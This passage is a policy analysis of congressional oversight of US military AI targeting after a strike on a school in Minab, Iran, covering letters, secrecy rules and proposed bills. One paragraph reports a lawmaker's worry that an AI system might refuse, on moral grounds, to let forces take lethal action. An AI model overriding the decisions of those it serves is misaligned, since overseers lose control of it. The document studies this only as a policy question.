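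A Pentagon official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of US weaknesses. That worry is reasonable because software can compare hundreds of old test results in minutes. But rival governments had years to download the old reports, so withholding new ones would protect more than withholding those.

### Audits compared with leaks

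CNN's sources said commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the opening strikes on Iran. Even a very well-placed source is unlikely to have seen a representative sample of cases, but an auditor could estimate how often this happened by drawing 500 of the campaign's 13,000 target files at random. She could count the warnings, the warnings that someone dismissed, and the sites that had changed since the last picture. If ten of the 500 sites had changed, the rate for the whole campaign would probably be between 1 and 3.7 per cent, or roughly 125 to 475 files.

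Auditors can also make officials answer in writing under their own names, as Colby did. But auditors work slowly, depend on the records that staff kept, and answer only the questions they choose to ask. Auditors examining whether the NGA integrated Maven may never check whether an analyst looked at the picture.

Outside experts cannot check the method if only people with security clearances can read the result. They cannot tell whether "significant progress" rests on visits to ten commands or to one. Legislators who read the classified version cannot quote it in a public debate or show it to an independent engineer, and the families of people killed in strikes cannot use it at all. Some of that secrecy is necessary, but the NGA's inspector general printed what appears to be the same recommendation that the Pentagon's listing withholds, so at least part of the report could have been public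 from the start.

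## What legislators have asked, and how secrecy limits the answers

Members of Congress can ask about a strike within days and publish their questions, while auditors take months to report. Eleven days after a missile hit the school in Minab, 46 senators sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the strike. Legislators kept asking until the autumn but received very little information in public. They may have received some answers in classified replies, which would not be public.

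| Date in 2026 | Who asked | What they wanted | Known public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 46 senators | Answers on Minab, AI and civilian protection within a week | None |
| 12 March | 120 House Democrats | The Minab findings and AI's part in the war | None |
| 25 March | Six senators | Details of AI companies' military work | None |
| 27 March | 25 senators | A committee inquiry, report and public hearing | None |
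| June | Senate Armed Services Committee | Unredacted investigations of civilian harm | A clause in the committee's bill |
| 6 July | Senator Elizabeth Warren | Full contracts with eight AI companies | None |
| 13 July | 25 senators | The Minab report and a plan to prevent a repeat | "The investigation is ongoing" |
| 21 September | Three senators | Unrestricted access for inspectors general | None |
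| 29 October | Two House Democrats | A closed briefing on White House chatbot records | None |

### The March letters

In their letter (Office of Senator Peters, 2026), the 46 senators asked what the intended target was, and how and when analysts had determined the building's purpose. They asked whether AI tools had helped to plan or carry out the strike. They also requested a copy of any procedures that service members use to verify AI-generated targets. These would be more useful than a yes-or-no answer about AI use, because a "yes" could mean only that AI had produced a weather forecast. The procedures would show whether a reviewer must look at the original image or may rely on a summary.

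A day later, according to The National, 120 House Democrats asked what part AI had played in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations". They also asked which Palantir tools planners had used. Officials have said little about AI's role in legal work. If a language model drafted the legal note for a target folder, it could copy the words "naval base" from an old database entry, and a hurried lawyer might approve the note without learning how old the entry was.

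No Republican signed either letter, and John Fetterman was the only Democratic senator who refused to. Republican senator John Kennedy did apologise on CNN for the strike, calling it "a terrible, terrible mistake". Republican support mattered because the majority party chairs the committees, and the chairs largely control hearings and subpoenas. The Pentagon can usually ignore a letter from minority members without breaking the law.

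On 27 March, 25 senators therefore wrote to Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, to request a bipartisan investigation that would end in a report and a public hearing (Office of Senator Warnock, 2026). They wanted to know who approved the targets, how the military had used outdated intelligence, and what role AI had played in selecting the school. In such an inquiry, the committee could have questioned commanders under oath. Sixteen of the 25 signed another letter in July, requesting the military's own report without mentioning a committee inquiry.

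### The travel money

In June, Republican senators joined Democrats in adding a clause to the annual defence authorization bill that would cap spending from the defence secretary's travel funds at 25 per cent until he handed over several overdue items. According to *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), these included unredacted investigations of the Minab strike and of strikes in Yemen in April 2025, with all relevant supporting documents. The senators also wanted unedited video of US attacks on alleged drug boats.

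This demand carried a penalty, and Congress almost always passes the annual defence bill. But the clause binds Hegseth only if it is in the final law, and travel money is a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget. Lawmakers had already pressed for the boat videos in the previous year's bill and were now asking again.

The clause would send the documents to the House and Senate armed services committees, so the public might still learn nothing. The clause also leaves room for argument about which documents are "relevant". A log of the warnings Maven displayed would matter a great deal to an inquiry into the software, but the Pentagon might consider the log irrelevant to the strike.

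In the House, Ansari's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would require the Pentagon to report on how AI was used to plan, carry out and evaluate strikes in Iran between 28 February and 10 June. The report would be due within 60 days of the bill's enactment.

### The Pentagon's replies

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, testified in May that the Minab investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). His description is odd, because satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base since at least 2016.

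On 13 July, 25 U.S. senators gave Hegseth and Cooper a week to provide the complete report, an unclassified version for the public, a plan of specific corrections and a briefing. Asking for both versions was sensible because secrecy might justify keeping the full report from the public, but it would not explain why Congress had neither version.

A Pentagon official told Reuters, "The investigation is ongoing." Crust News reported that by October the report had been nearly finished for months. "Ongoing" can still be literally true if a senior officer is reviewing a draft. Officials can give that answer for as long as they like without explaining which parts of the report are secret.

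President Trump cast doubt on whether the military would ever know what happened. "I don't think it was us," he said on 24 June, about three months after a preliminary US assessment pointed to an American missile. A published finding that confirmed the assessment would contradict him.

Warren was also unable to get information about the Pentagon's AI contracts. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. According to Warren (2026), it gave no details beyond saying that the contracts allowed "lawful operational use", despite earlier requests from Congress. She asked for the full terms and for the tests the Pentagon uses to compare models from different suppliers.

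Warren also asked whether the military used AI at any stage of target selection. Hegseth had largely answered that on 30 April, when he told senators that AI's advantages extended to "targeting cycles" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). She then asked how the Pentagon checks the accuracy of targeting information from AI, which is a harder and more important question. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had cited no test of accuracy in his May testimony.

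### The September hearing and letter

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, held the hearing on 16 September. Its co-chairs are James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican. It can publicise a problem, but it cannot write defence legislation or compel the Pentagon to send a witness.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, all from outside the US government:

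- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston

Witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). For more than a decade, Human Rights Watch has studied the consequences of removing human control from decisions about force. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), it also draws on its research into Israel's automated tools in Gaza.

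These witnesses knew the public evidence well, but none could draw on the Pentagon's files to say how long reviewers had spent on targets in Iran. Congress still relied on journalists for much of what it knew, and the documents submitted for the record included +972 Magazine's investigation of Lavender and a New York Times article about a drone that killed three Ukrainians.

Some Republicans have the opposite worry. At a House roundtable in April, John McGuire of Virginia feared that an AI system might, on moral grounds, stop US forces from taking lethal action (Office of Representative Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). He and the September witnesses would need much the same evidence to test their concerns: a log of what the system recommended, what it refused to do, and how the operator responded.

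Five days after the hearing, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate Minab and the false report about the Chinese ship. IANS reports that they also wanted inspectors to look for other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting that nobody had disclosed, which legislators who rely on the press cannot ask about.

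The value of this approach depends on how independent the inspectors are. House Oversight Democrats (2025) regarded Hegseth's overhaul of the Pentagon inspector general's office as a threat to investigations and whistleblowers, and in November 2025 they demanded documents about it. Policy officials also refused some of the office's requests during its review of the civilian harm programme.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published on 2 November, lists further questions about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

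### Who may read a secret file

Senators and representatives need no security clearance to see classified material, because their office makes them eligible, although House members must first take an oath of secrecy. But not every member can read every file, because the executive branch largely decides which committees receive a document, and committees have their own rules for showing it to other members. If the Senate Armed Services Committee received the full Minab report, marked top secret, a senator on the committee could probably read it in a secure room but could not take it home.

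The Pentagon keeps some information in special access programmes, each open only to people approved for it. It must report on these programmes to the defence committees, but for the most sensitive ones the defence secretary may limit the details to the committees' chairs and senior minority members. If a sensor in one of those programmes had photographed Minab, most committee members might receive a report that left out the photographs.

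Congressional staff need clearances because a senator might have only forty minutes for a report that runs to thousands of pages. An aide who understood targeting could spend a week on it and notice that two supposedly independent checks had used the same old picture. Committee staff often have high clearances, but aides in a member's own office usually have less access. Even fewer people have both the clearance and the technical knowledge to interpret a software log.

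Witnesses also refuse to discuss some matters in open session. Early in the war, Senator Mark Kelly asked Major General Steven Marks about LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone, and whether AI was assisting targeting decisions in Iran. Marks replied that he could not go into great depth in an open hearing about what was inside the drone, according to Capitol Releases. The drone's design may well need protection, but whether AI was assisting targeting was much less sensitive, and Cooper soon appeared in a video publicising the use of AI tools.

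### What members may say after a closed briefing

A member of Congress who attends a closed briefing may repeat public facts and give a general opinion, but may not reveal the classified evidence for that opinion. In late 2025 Admiral Frank Bradley showed lawmakers video of a US strike on survivors aboard an alleged drug boat, according to *Top admiral briefs lawmakers on boat strike as watchdog faults Hegseth* (The Public's Radio). Jim Himes, a Democrat, called it one of the most troubling things he had seen in public service. Tom Cotton, a Republican, defended the strikes as lawful. Voters could not see the video, so they had no good way to judge who was right.

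A classified briefing can even make legislators say less in public. If a senator reads in a newspaper that commanders bypassed warnings and then hears the same thing in a briefing, she may hesitate to repeat it because she could seem to be confirming a secret.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But the House or Senate can discipline a member who reveals secrets this way, and officials may share less with Congress afterwards. The Senate Intelligence Committee can seek to publish secrets over a president's objection, but publication requires a vote of the full Senate.

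### Public requests and company secrets

Journalists and bereaved families can request records under the Freedom of Information Act. Its exemptions give the Pentagon no authority to withhold anything from Congress, but at least four could block parts of a public request for the Minab file:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, such as a picture from a spy satellite.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, including intelligence sources and some government mapping data.
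- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information, such as Palantir's method for ranking targets.
- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice, such as a military lawyer's draft opinion on the strike.

Officials must release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. According to Just Security, the Pentagon withheld the investigation report on the August 2021 Kabul drone strike because it was classified. The New York Times sued and obtained a partly redacted copy in early 2023, so at least some of the report had been fit for release.

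A record can stay closed to protect a company's secrets even after the military secrets in it have expired. If a log entry showed that Maven ranked a building fourth on a list of targets, the Pentagon might declassify the location, but Palantir could still object to publishing the ranking formula. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority can face prosecution. A congressional committee can demand such material anyway, but the Pentagon may not have it, because buying commercial software often gives the government the right to use a program but not its source code or training data.

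Warner and five other senators wrote in March to the heads of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI, asking whether company engineers with security clearances had a way to warn bosses without clearances about misuse, and whether any contract limited what the companies could tell Congress (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). For example, an engineer working with a targeting team might see an analyst approve forty targets without opening a picture, but be unable to tell her chief executive. The chief executive, who would know how the company had tested the model, would then not learn that analysts had stopped checking its output.

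### Four obstacles to an answer

Legislators can fail to get an answer for several reasons, each needing a different remedy: officials withhold the information, people who cannot see one another's files each hold only part of it, nobody recorded it, or nobody understands it.

The Minab report exists but is being withheld. Someone with authority could send it to Congress immediately, and a subpoena or a condition on funding might force its release.

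When information is compartmented, each office has only part of it. A 2019 note about the Minab school, for example, never reached the target database. Releasing one file will not solve this, because somebody may have to compare two files to find the important fact. An inspector general with access to every office could make that comparison.

Legislators cannot obtain some information even by subpoena, because nobody recorded it. CENTCOM, for example, said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped select the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

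The National Archives says agencies should keep records of AI use when they rely on it for decisions or official business, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). But each agency decides when a personal convenience becomes an official record. An analyst might regard a chatbot summary as a convenience, even if it determined which ten of forty sites her commander considered.

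Wilkinson reports that in October Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, asked what records the White House keeps of its conversations with chatbots. They cited a report that Trump had asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president. They argued that the law on presidential records covers both the questions and the answers. If Trump's staff did not save them, a later Congress will not be able to recover Grok's answers.

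Officials can also have complete records and still not understand how well their system works. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that model tests reveal little about behaviour in the hurried, hierarchical conditions of a military operation and do not capture the gradual loss of human skills. A model might pass every test in an office while tired analysts in the third week of a war accept nearly everything it suggests. Publishing the test results would not reveal this, so someone would have to study the analysts at work.

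Congress can face more than one obstacle to answering the same question. To learn whether AI contributed to the Minab strike, it might need the unreleased report, records from several offices, and a summary that nobody saved. Even with all of these, an investigator might not be able to tell whether the reviewer would have caught the mistake without the software.

### Scrutiny in Britain and Israel

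In 2023, the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee of Britain's House of Lords publicly questioned a software engineer, a researcher on existential risk and a professor of international relations at its twelfth session (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The inquiry concerned general policy, which is easier to discuss openly than a file on a specific target. British information law also requires officials to weigh the public interest before withholding material on most defence grounds, a test that the US exemption for properly classified information lacks.

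In Israel, the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee does much of its work in closed session, and a military censor can block publication of security information. The public therefore seldom learns what members have asked about systems such as the Gospel and Lavender.

### The case for secrecy, and how far it goes

Some of the secrecy protects people. A target folder may identify a shed as a missile store because one of its five delivery drivers told US intelligence. If the Pentagon published that detail, Iran would have five suspects. The date and angle of a satellite picture could also help Iran work out when the satellite passes overhead and move launchers at other times.

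Publishing the safeguards could also endanger civilians. An enemy that knew the software rejected any site labeled as a school on public maps could put that label on a missile store. US forces might then stop trusting the label, which would put real schools at greater risk. And investigators need service members to admit mistakes, which they may be less willing to do if they expect their words to become public.

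The Pentagon can still share such details with Congress through cleared staff and closed sessions, which exist for that purpose. Legislators also asked for some information that these reasons for secrecy do not cover. The table lists some of their questions and the harm that a public answer to each might do.

| Question | What an enemy might learn | What the Pentagon could publish |
|---|---|---|
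| Did US forces hit the school? | Almost nothing, because Iran controls the site | Yes or no |
| Who approved the target? | The names of officers | The level of command |
| Did AI help to select it? | Little, if the answer omits technical details | Yes or no, and at which step |
| How outdated was the intelligence? | Possibly which satellite took the picture | The year of the latest picture used |
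| How do staff verify AI-generated targets? | Thresholds and blind spots | The required steps and who performs them |
| What do the AI contracts permit? | Some details of secret networks | Limits on use and duties to test |
| How does the Pentagon compare models' accuracy? | Which targets each model tends to miss | The test method, without detailed scores |

Officials have disclosed comparable information when it suited them. Stanley demonstrated Maven at a Palantir conference, and he described Grok's contribution to the strikes in a court case about gas turbines. Those disclosures make it hard to argue that the Pentagon could not say whether AI helped select one building, though they do not prove that everything else is safe to publish.

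President Barack Obama's 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely show that an official has done so, because they would first need to read the classified document.

CENTCOM has previously published a detailed investigation during a war. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Within seven months, while US forces were still fighting in the country, CENTCOM released a redacted report of about 3,000 pages. It covered the equipment failures and how the crew mistook the hospital for another building. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

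## Proposed rules, and the limits suppliers have tried to set

While the Pentagon withheld the Minab report, members of Congress drafted rules for the software. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in combat concerns weapons, so they had to decide how far to extend it to programs that only suggest targets. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had already tried to set limits by contract, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

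### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this standard, a person need not approve every shot. An air-defence battery, for example, may fire at incoming rockets by itself if a commander has decided where and when to switch it on and understands how it will behave.

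Under the directive, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, such as a drone that can search a valley for missile launchers and attack any it finds. Senior officials must approve the weapon again before troops receive it. They look for realistic tests, a legal review, and controls that operators can understand. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report and explain waivers of the directive to the defence committees, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

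Software that recommends targets mostly falls outside this procedure. The directive governs weapon systems, and a program that only ranks possible targets is not itself a weapon. Even if the program were part of one, the directive would class the weapon as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected the targets. Semi-autonomous weapons may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them. They still need testing, but they generally don't need the senior review.

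If Maven ranks 1,000 sites and an officer clicks on each one, for this purpose a human has selected 1,000 targets, whether she studied each site for an hour or ten seconds.

The House of Representatives proposed to change this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, who called the plan a "big change". Clark said planners used to ask software for a way to destroy a particular thing, and now ask it what to attack and with which weapons. The older process had some built-in checks because many specialists had to agree. A program may take the same factors into account, but its users can seldom see how it weighed them.

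### Six Senate bills

In May and June 2026, seven senators introduced six bills on military AI. Tom Cotton was the only Republican among them. The table draws on Just Security's section-by-section comparison.

| Sponsors and bill | What the Pentagon would have to do | What would change for someone reviewing suggested targets |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Test and certify systems, and sort them by how much human judgement each needs | Closer supervision of riskier systems |
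| Schiff, Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | A duty to assess the output against US and international law |
| Slotkin, AI Guardrails Act | Keep AI out of three uses | Nothing |
| Gillibrand, Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Monitor, document and audit high-consequence AI | Further human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs |
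| Kelly, Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Design and test systems so that people understand them, and keep records of targeting decisions | Training on what the system does badly |
| Kelly and Cotton, Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act | Study how AI affects the skills and performance of staff | Nothing at first, though the findings could support later rules |

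Several of these bills might not apply to Maven. Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". That wording seems to reach Maven, but a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Maven is a planning platform and that the weapon is the missile. Schiff could answer that a platform that proposes the target, the munition and the direction of attack is part of the weapon in every way that matters to the people being attacked. Adding the words "or decision-support system" to the bill would settle the argument.

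Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), has a similar weakness. Its official purpose is to set requirements for human judgement "in the use of force by autonomous weapon systems". The bill's record-keeping requirement for targeting decisions would be very useful to someone investigating a strike planned with Maven, if it applied to such a strike.

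The sponsors also disagree about how good a system has to be. Most require rigorous testing but set no pass mark. Slotkin sets one only for waivers of her ban on autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement. The Secretary of Defense could grant a waiver in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. This test would not have applied to the early version of Maven, which reportedly did worse than human analysts and so would have failed it.

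Matching human accuracy also becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of targets grows. Just Security reports that the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran were ten times as many as staff could process in a day before Maven. If people and software both got 1 per cent of targets wrong, there would be one wrong target a day at the old pace and ten at the new one.

Schiff's testing rules are the most demanding. His bill would require trials in settings with a realistic civilian presence, regardless of how the Pentagon bought the system. Even a targeting tool fielded through a fast-track programme, which the Pentagon's test office might never examine, would need such a trial.

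Coons and Reed would give the Secretary more discretion. They would exempt certain weapons from legal and review requirements, including weapons under continuous human supervision that he judged "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. He would make that judgment as head of the department that wanted to use the weapon, and he would have to notify Congress, which could object.

### The defence authorization bill

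Few bills of this kind pass on their own, so their sponsors tried to include their proposals in the annual defence authorization bill. The previous year's act already contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Many were meant to speed up adoption, but the act also required the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing the models it uses.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on 10 June. The bill's new rules on AI and autonomous weapons largely followed Coons and Reed's language (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Senator Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen.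 Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

Most of the Senate committee's safeguards are in section 1647, which covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. Just Security describes its main requirements:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- The Pentagon must place each system in one of two risk tiers, and each tier requires a set level of human judgement.
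- Officials must review a system's design, including the risk to people who are not targets, and review the system again before fielding it.
- The Pentagon must test systems in realistic conditions and train staff to question, override or switch off their output.
- A central repository must record failures.

The committee defined ultimate human responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". That wording suits a drone, which an operator can call back. Maven uses no force, so there is nothing to terminate, and an officer who declines a suggestion has already intervened. The definition also requires that people understand the weapon's operational context and can ensure compliance with the law. This requirement could matter more for targeting software than the ability to terminate force, because an officer who never sees the date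 of the picture would have trouble meeting it.

The two tiers could turn out strict or lenient, depending on where the Pentagon put software that ranks targets. If it chose the higher tier, it might have to give reviewers more information or more time. Little would change if it chose the lower tier on the grounds that a person makes the final choice.

Section 1653 would direct the Secretary to issue regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command. The committee also adopted Slotkin's three prohibitions but dropped her waiver. The prohibitions bar using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to track or profile people in the United States, or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the bans to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

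The House passed its own version on 22 July. Section 1502, which Representative Sara Jacobs championed, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to MeriTalk, the programme would find, track, analyse and fix problems across the development, purchase and use of AI. Section 1524, also from Jacobs, would order the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the subcommittee's list of such systems included those for planning operations, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending engagements.

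Section 1524 is shorter than the Senate's section 1647 but covers Maven more explicitly. It lists the subjects that the new policy must address, including human responsibility, audit trails, testing and training, and leaves the details to the Pentagon. The policy might require a log of every suggestion and every rejection, or it might only repeat that humans remain responsible. *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, a House Armed Services subcommittee's early draft of this part of the bill, includes both the policy update and, directly before it, a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

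House and Senate negotiators combined the two versions in the autumn. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The committee's announcement does not list the AI safeguards that the negotiators kept. The section numbers above come from the earlier versions, and the negotiators could have changed, merged or dropped any of those sections.

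The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a few smaller items. Section 212 deals with the deputy directors of the Pentagon's test office and the "availability of annual reports", which the office had taken off its public website. Section 234 sets up a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. Neither heading concerns the review of targets.

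### A thousand targets in one day

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same example. The team described earlier, with 20 people always on duty, has 480 hours of staff time a day, or 28.8 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. One file lists a building as part of a naval base, but the newest picture is seven years old and the building has since become a school. The software ranks the site highly and gives no warning, and a reviewer approves it.

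Slotkin's bans would not affect this file, since a person approved the strike. The WARP Act would not affect it either, although a good study under that act might have shown how badly people review files after ten hours on shift. Section 1653 would identify who was responsible, which could make a commander more careful beforehand and would help an inquiry afterwards. Under Schiff's bill, though, the commander might be accountable for a whole "class of engagements", which could include every naval target struck that day.

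An incident repository should preserve a record of the mistake, but only if somebody recognises it as an AI failure. The image-recognition model may have labelled the old picture correctly, and Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data, so its engineers might not report an incident. Investigators also have to know whether AI was used, which CENTCOM could not establish for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The repository therefore first needs records of routine use, such as those Kelly would keep.

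Under section 1647, testers might have given Maven old pictures of places that had since changed, noticed that it did not flag them, and sent it back to the developers. But they would have needed to think of that test themselves, because the bill requires only realistic conditions and proof that a system works as intended. Maven could pass without catching any outdated pictures if nobody had intended it to catch them.

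Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, comes closest to stopping this strike. It would require a person to further review uncertain or anomalous outputs. If the software marked an output as uncertain because the picture behind it was seven years old, someone would have to look at the file again.

The extra review time would depend on how many files the software flagged. Suppose it flagged 50 of the 1,000 and each took an extra reviewer an hour. If the team spent no other time on those files, it would have 430 hours left for the other 950, or about 27 minutes each instead of 28.8. With 300 flagged files, the rest would get about 15 minutes each. Commanders would then be tempted to raise the threshold for a flag, much as Israeli officers said they lowered Lavender's threshold when they needed more targets.

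| Rule | Record of what happened | Warning before the strike | Slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 as it stands | No | No | No |
| Senate section 1647 | If someone reports a failure | If testers looked for outdated data | Only if the higher tier demanded longer review |
| Senate section 1653 | The responsible chain of command | No | No |
| House section 1502 | If someone reports an incident | Only for later strikes | No |
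| House section 1524 | Probably, through an audit trail | If the new policy required one | If the new policy required it |
| Schiff's bill | The accountable commander, and any reported failure | If tests with civilians exposed the problem | No |
| Gillibrand's bill | Yes, for high-consequence AI | If the software recognised its own uncertainty | For flagged files |
| Kelly's record-keeping | Yes, if it covers planning software | No | No |
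| Slotkin's bans | No | No | No |

A warning would not have been enough if commanders could dismiss it, as they reportedly did before the attack on Iran. Requiring officers to write down a reason for each dismissal would create a record when the decision was made, and might make some of them reconsider.

### Gaps and objections

None of the bills limits the pace of review or sets a minimum for what a reviewer must examine. Just Security counts this among the largest gaps, and asks how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs for her approval to be a real safeguard. A minimum review time alone would be crude, because a reviewer could spend twenty minutes on the wrong picture. Legislators could instead require her to compare the file with a recent image. At ten minutes a file, that check would use about 167 of the team's 480 hours.

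The bills also focus on the final decision to use force, although AI may have shaped the choice weeks earlier. Just Security sees little extra risk if an analyst uses software to search satellite images and then checks the results herself. It sees more risk in the steps between that search and the strike, such as nominating targets or inferring from a person's daily movements that he is a fighter. By the time an officer approves the strike, these earlier judgements may look like established facts. Section 1524 would partly close this gap, because the House's list of systems includes target development.

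Harm to civilians gets less attention than technical failure. No Senate bill systematically requires the Pentagon to assess how an AI system might affect civilians before using it, or to check what part AI played after civilians die. Kelly would protect a civilian harm office in law but gives it no role in reviewing AI, and the Pentagon has already cut most of the existing programme. A repository designed this way might record that a model crashed but miss that its users bombed a clinic.

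The bills barely address strikes outside armed conflict, where human rights law sets a stricter standard for killing. Just Security gives the attacks on alleged drug boats as an example.

William Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". But he also warned against constraining it so tightly that forces miss opportunities, and expected that the hard part would be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the software improved. For example, a law that required two people to check every detection might make sense for a model that finds 60 per cent of tanks, but waste a great deal of time with one that finds 99 per cent. Congress could reduce this problem by giving the rule an expiry date or tying it to a measured error rate. The second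 option would require the Pentagon to measure that rate.

The administration wants fewer delays. In his January strategy, Hegseth treated slowness as the greater risk. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June the president also pressed the security agencies to speed up. Just Security observes that the US military tends to resist limits on the pace or scale of its operations.

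Commanders have a good argument against a compulsory half-hour review when a launcher is about to fire a missile at a city, because people could die during the delay. The argument is much weaker for a building that has been on a target list for fifteen years. By General Caine's count, roughly 9,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran were planned in advance. A rule could require a recent image for planned targets and allow a shorter check for fleeting ones, since the targeting manual already treats the two differently.

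Critics outside the military mostly feared that Congress would do too little. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged legislators to put strong safeguards in the final bill. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, had earlier welcomed the Senate committee's proposed reviews of AI models and incident repository. In July, Representative Don Beyer introduced the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, which would place autonomous weapons and AI-enabled systems under human command responsibility.

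### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025, Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The company wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon, following Hegseth's January strategy, insisted on the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the day before the deadline.

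On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving them up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI disclosed its own agreement with the Pentagon. The war with Iran began the next morning, and US staff kept using Claude inside Maven.

Congress gave the government powers over supply-chain risks so that it could keep out equipment that an enemy might sabotage or use for spying. Designating a product a supply-chain risk can stop other contractors from using it in their military work, as well as ending the supplier's own contract. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, might have to remove Claude from the software its engineers use on a Pentagon project.

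In March, Anthropic filed two cases, one in California and one in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. A judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions later that month, finding that they looked like punishment for the company's public criticism. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation challenged there while it considered the case. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported on 25 September that a federal appeals court had sided with the Pentagon, which left the blacklisting from military contracts in force. A court that upholds such a designation decides whether the government acted within its powers, not whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

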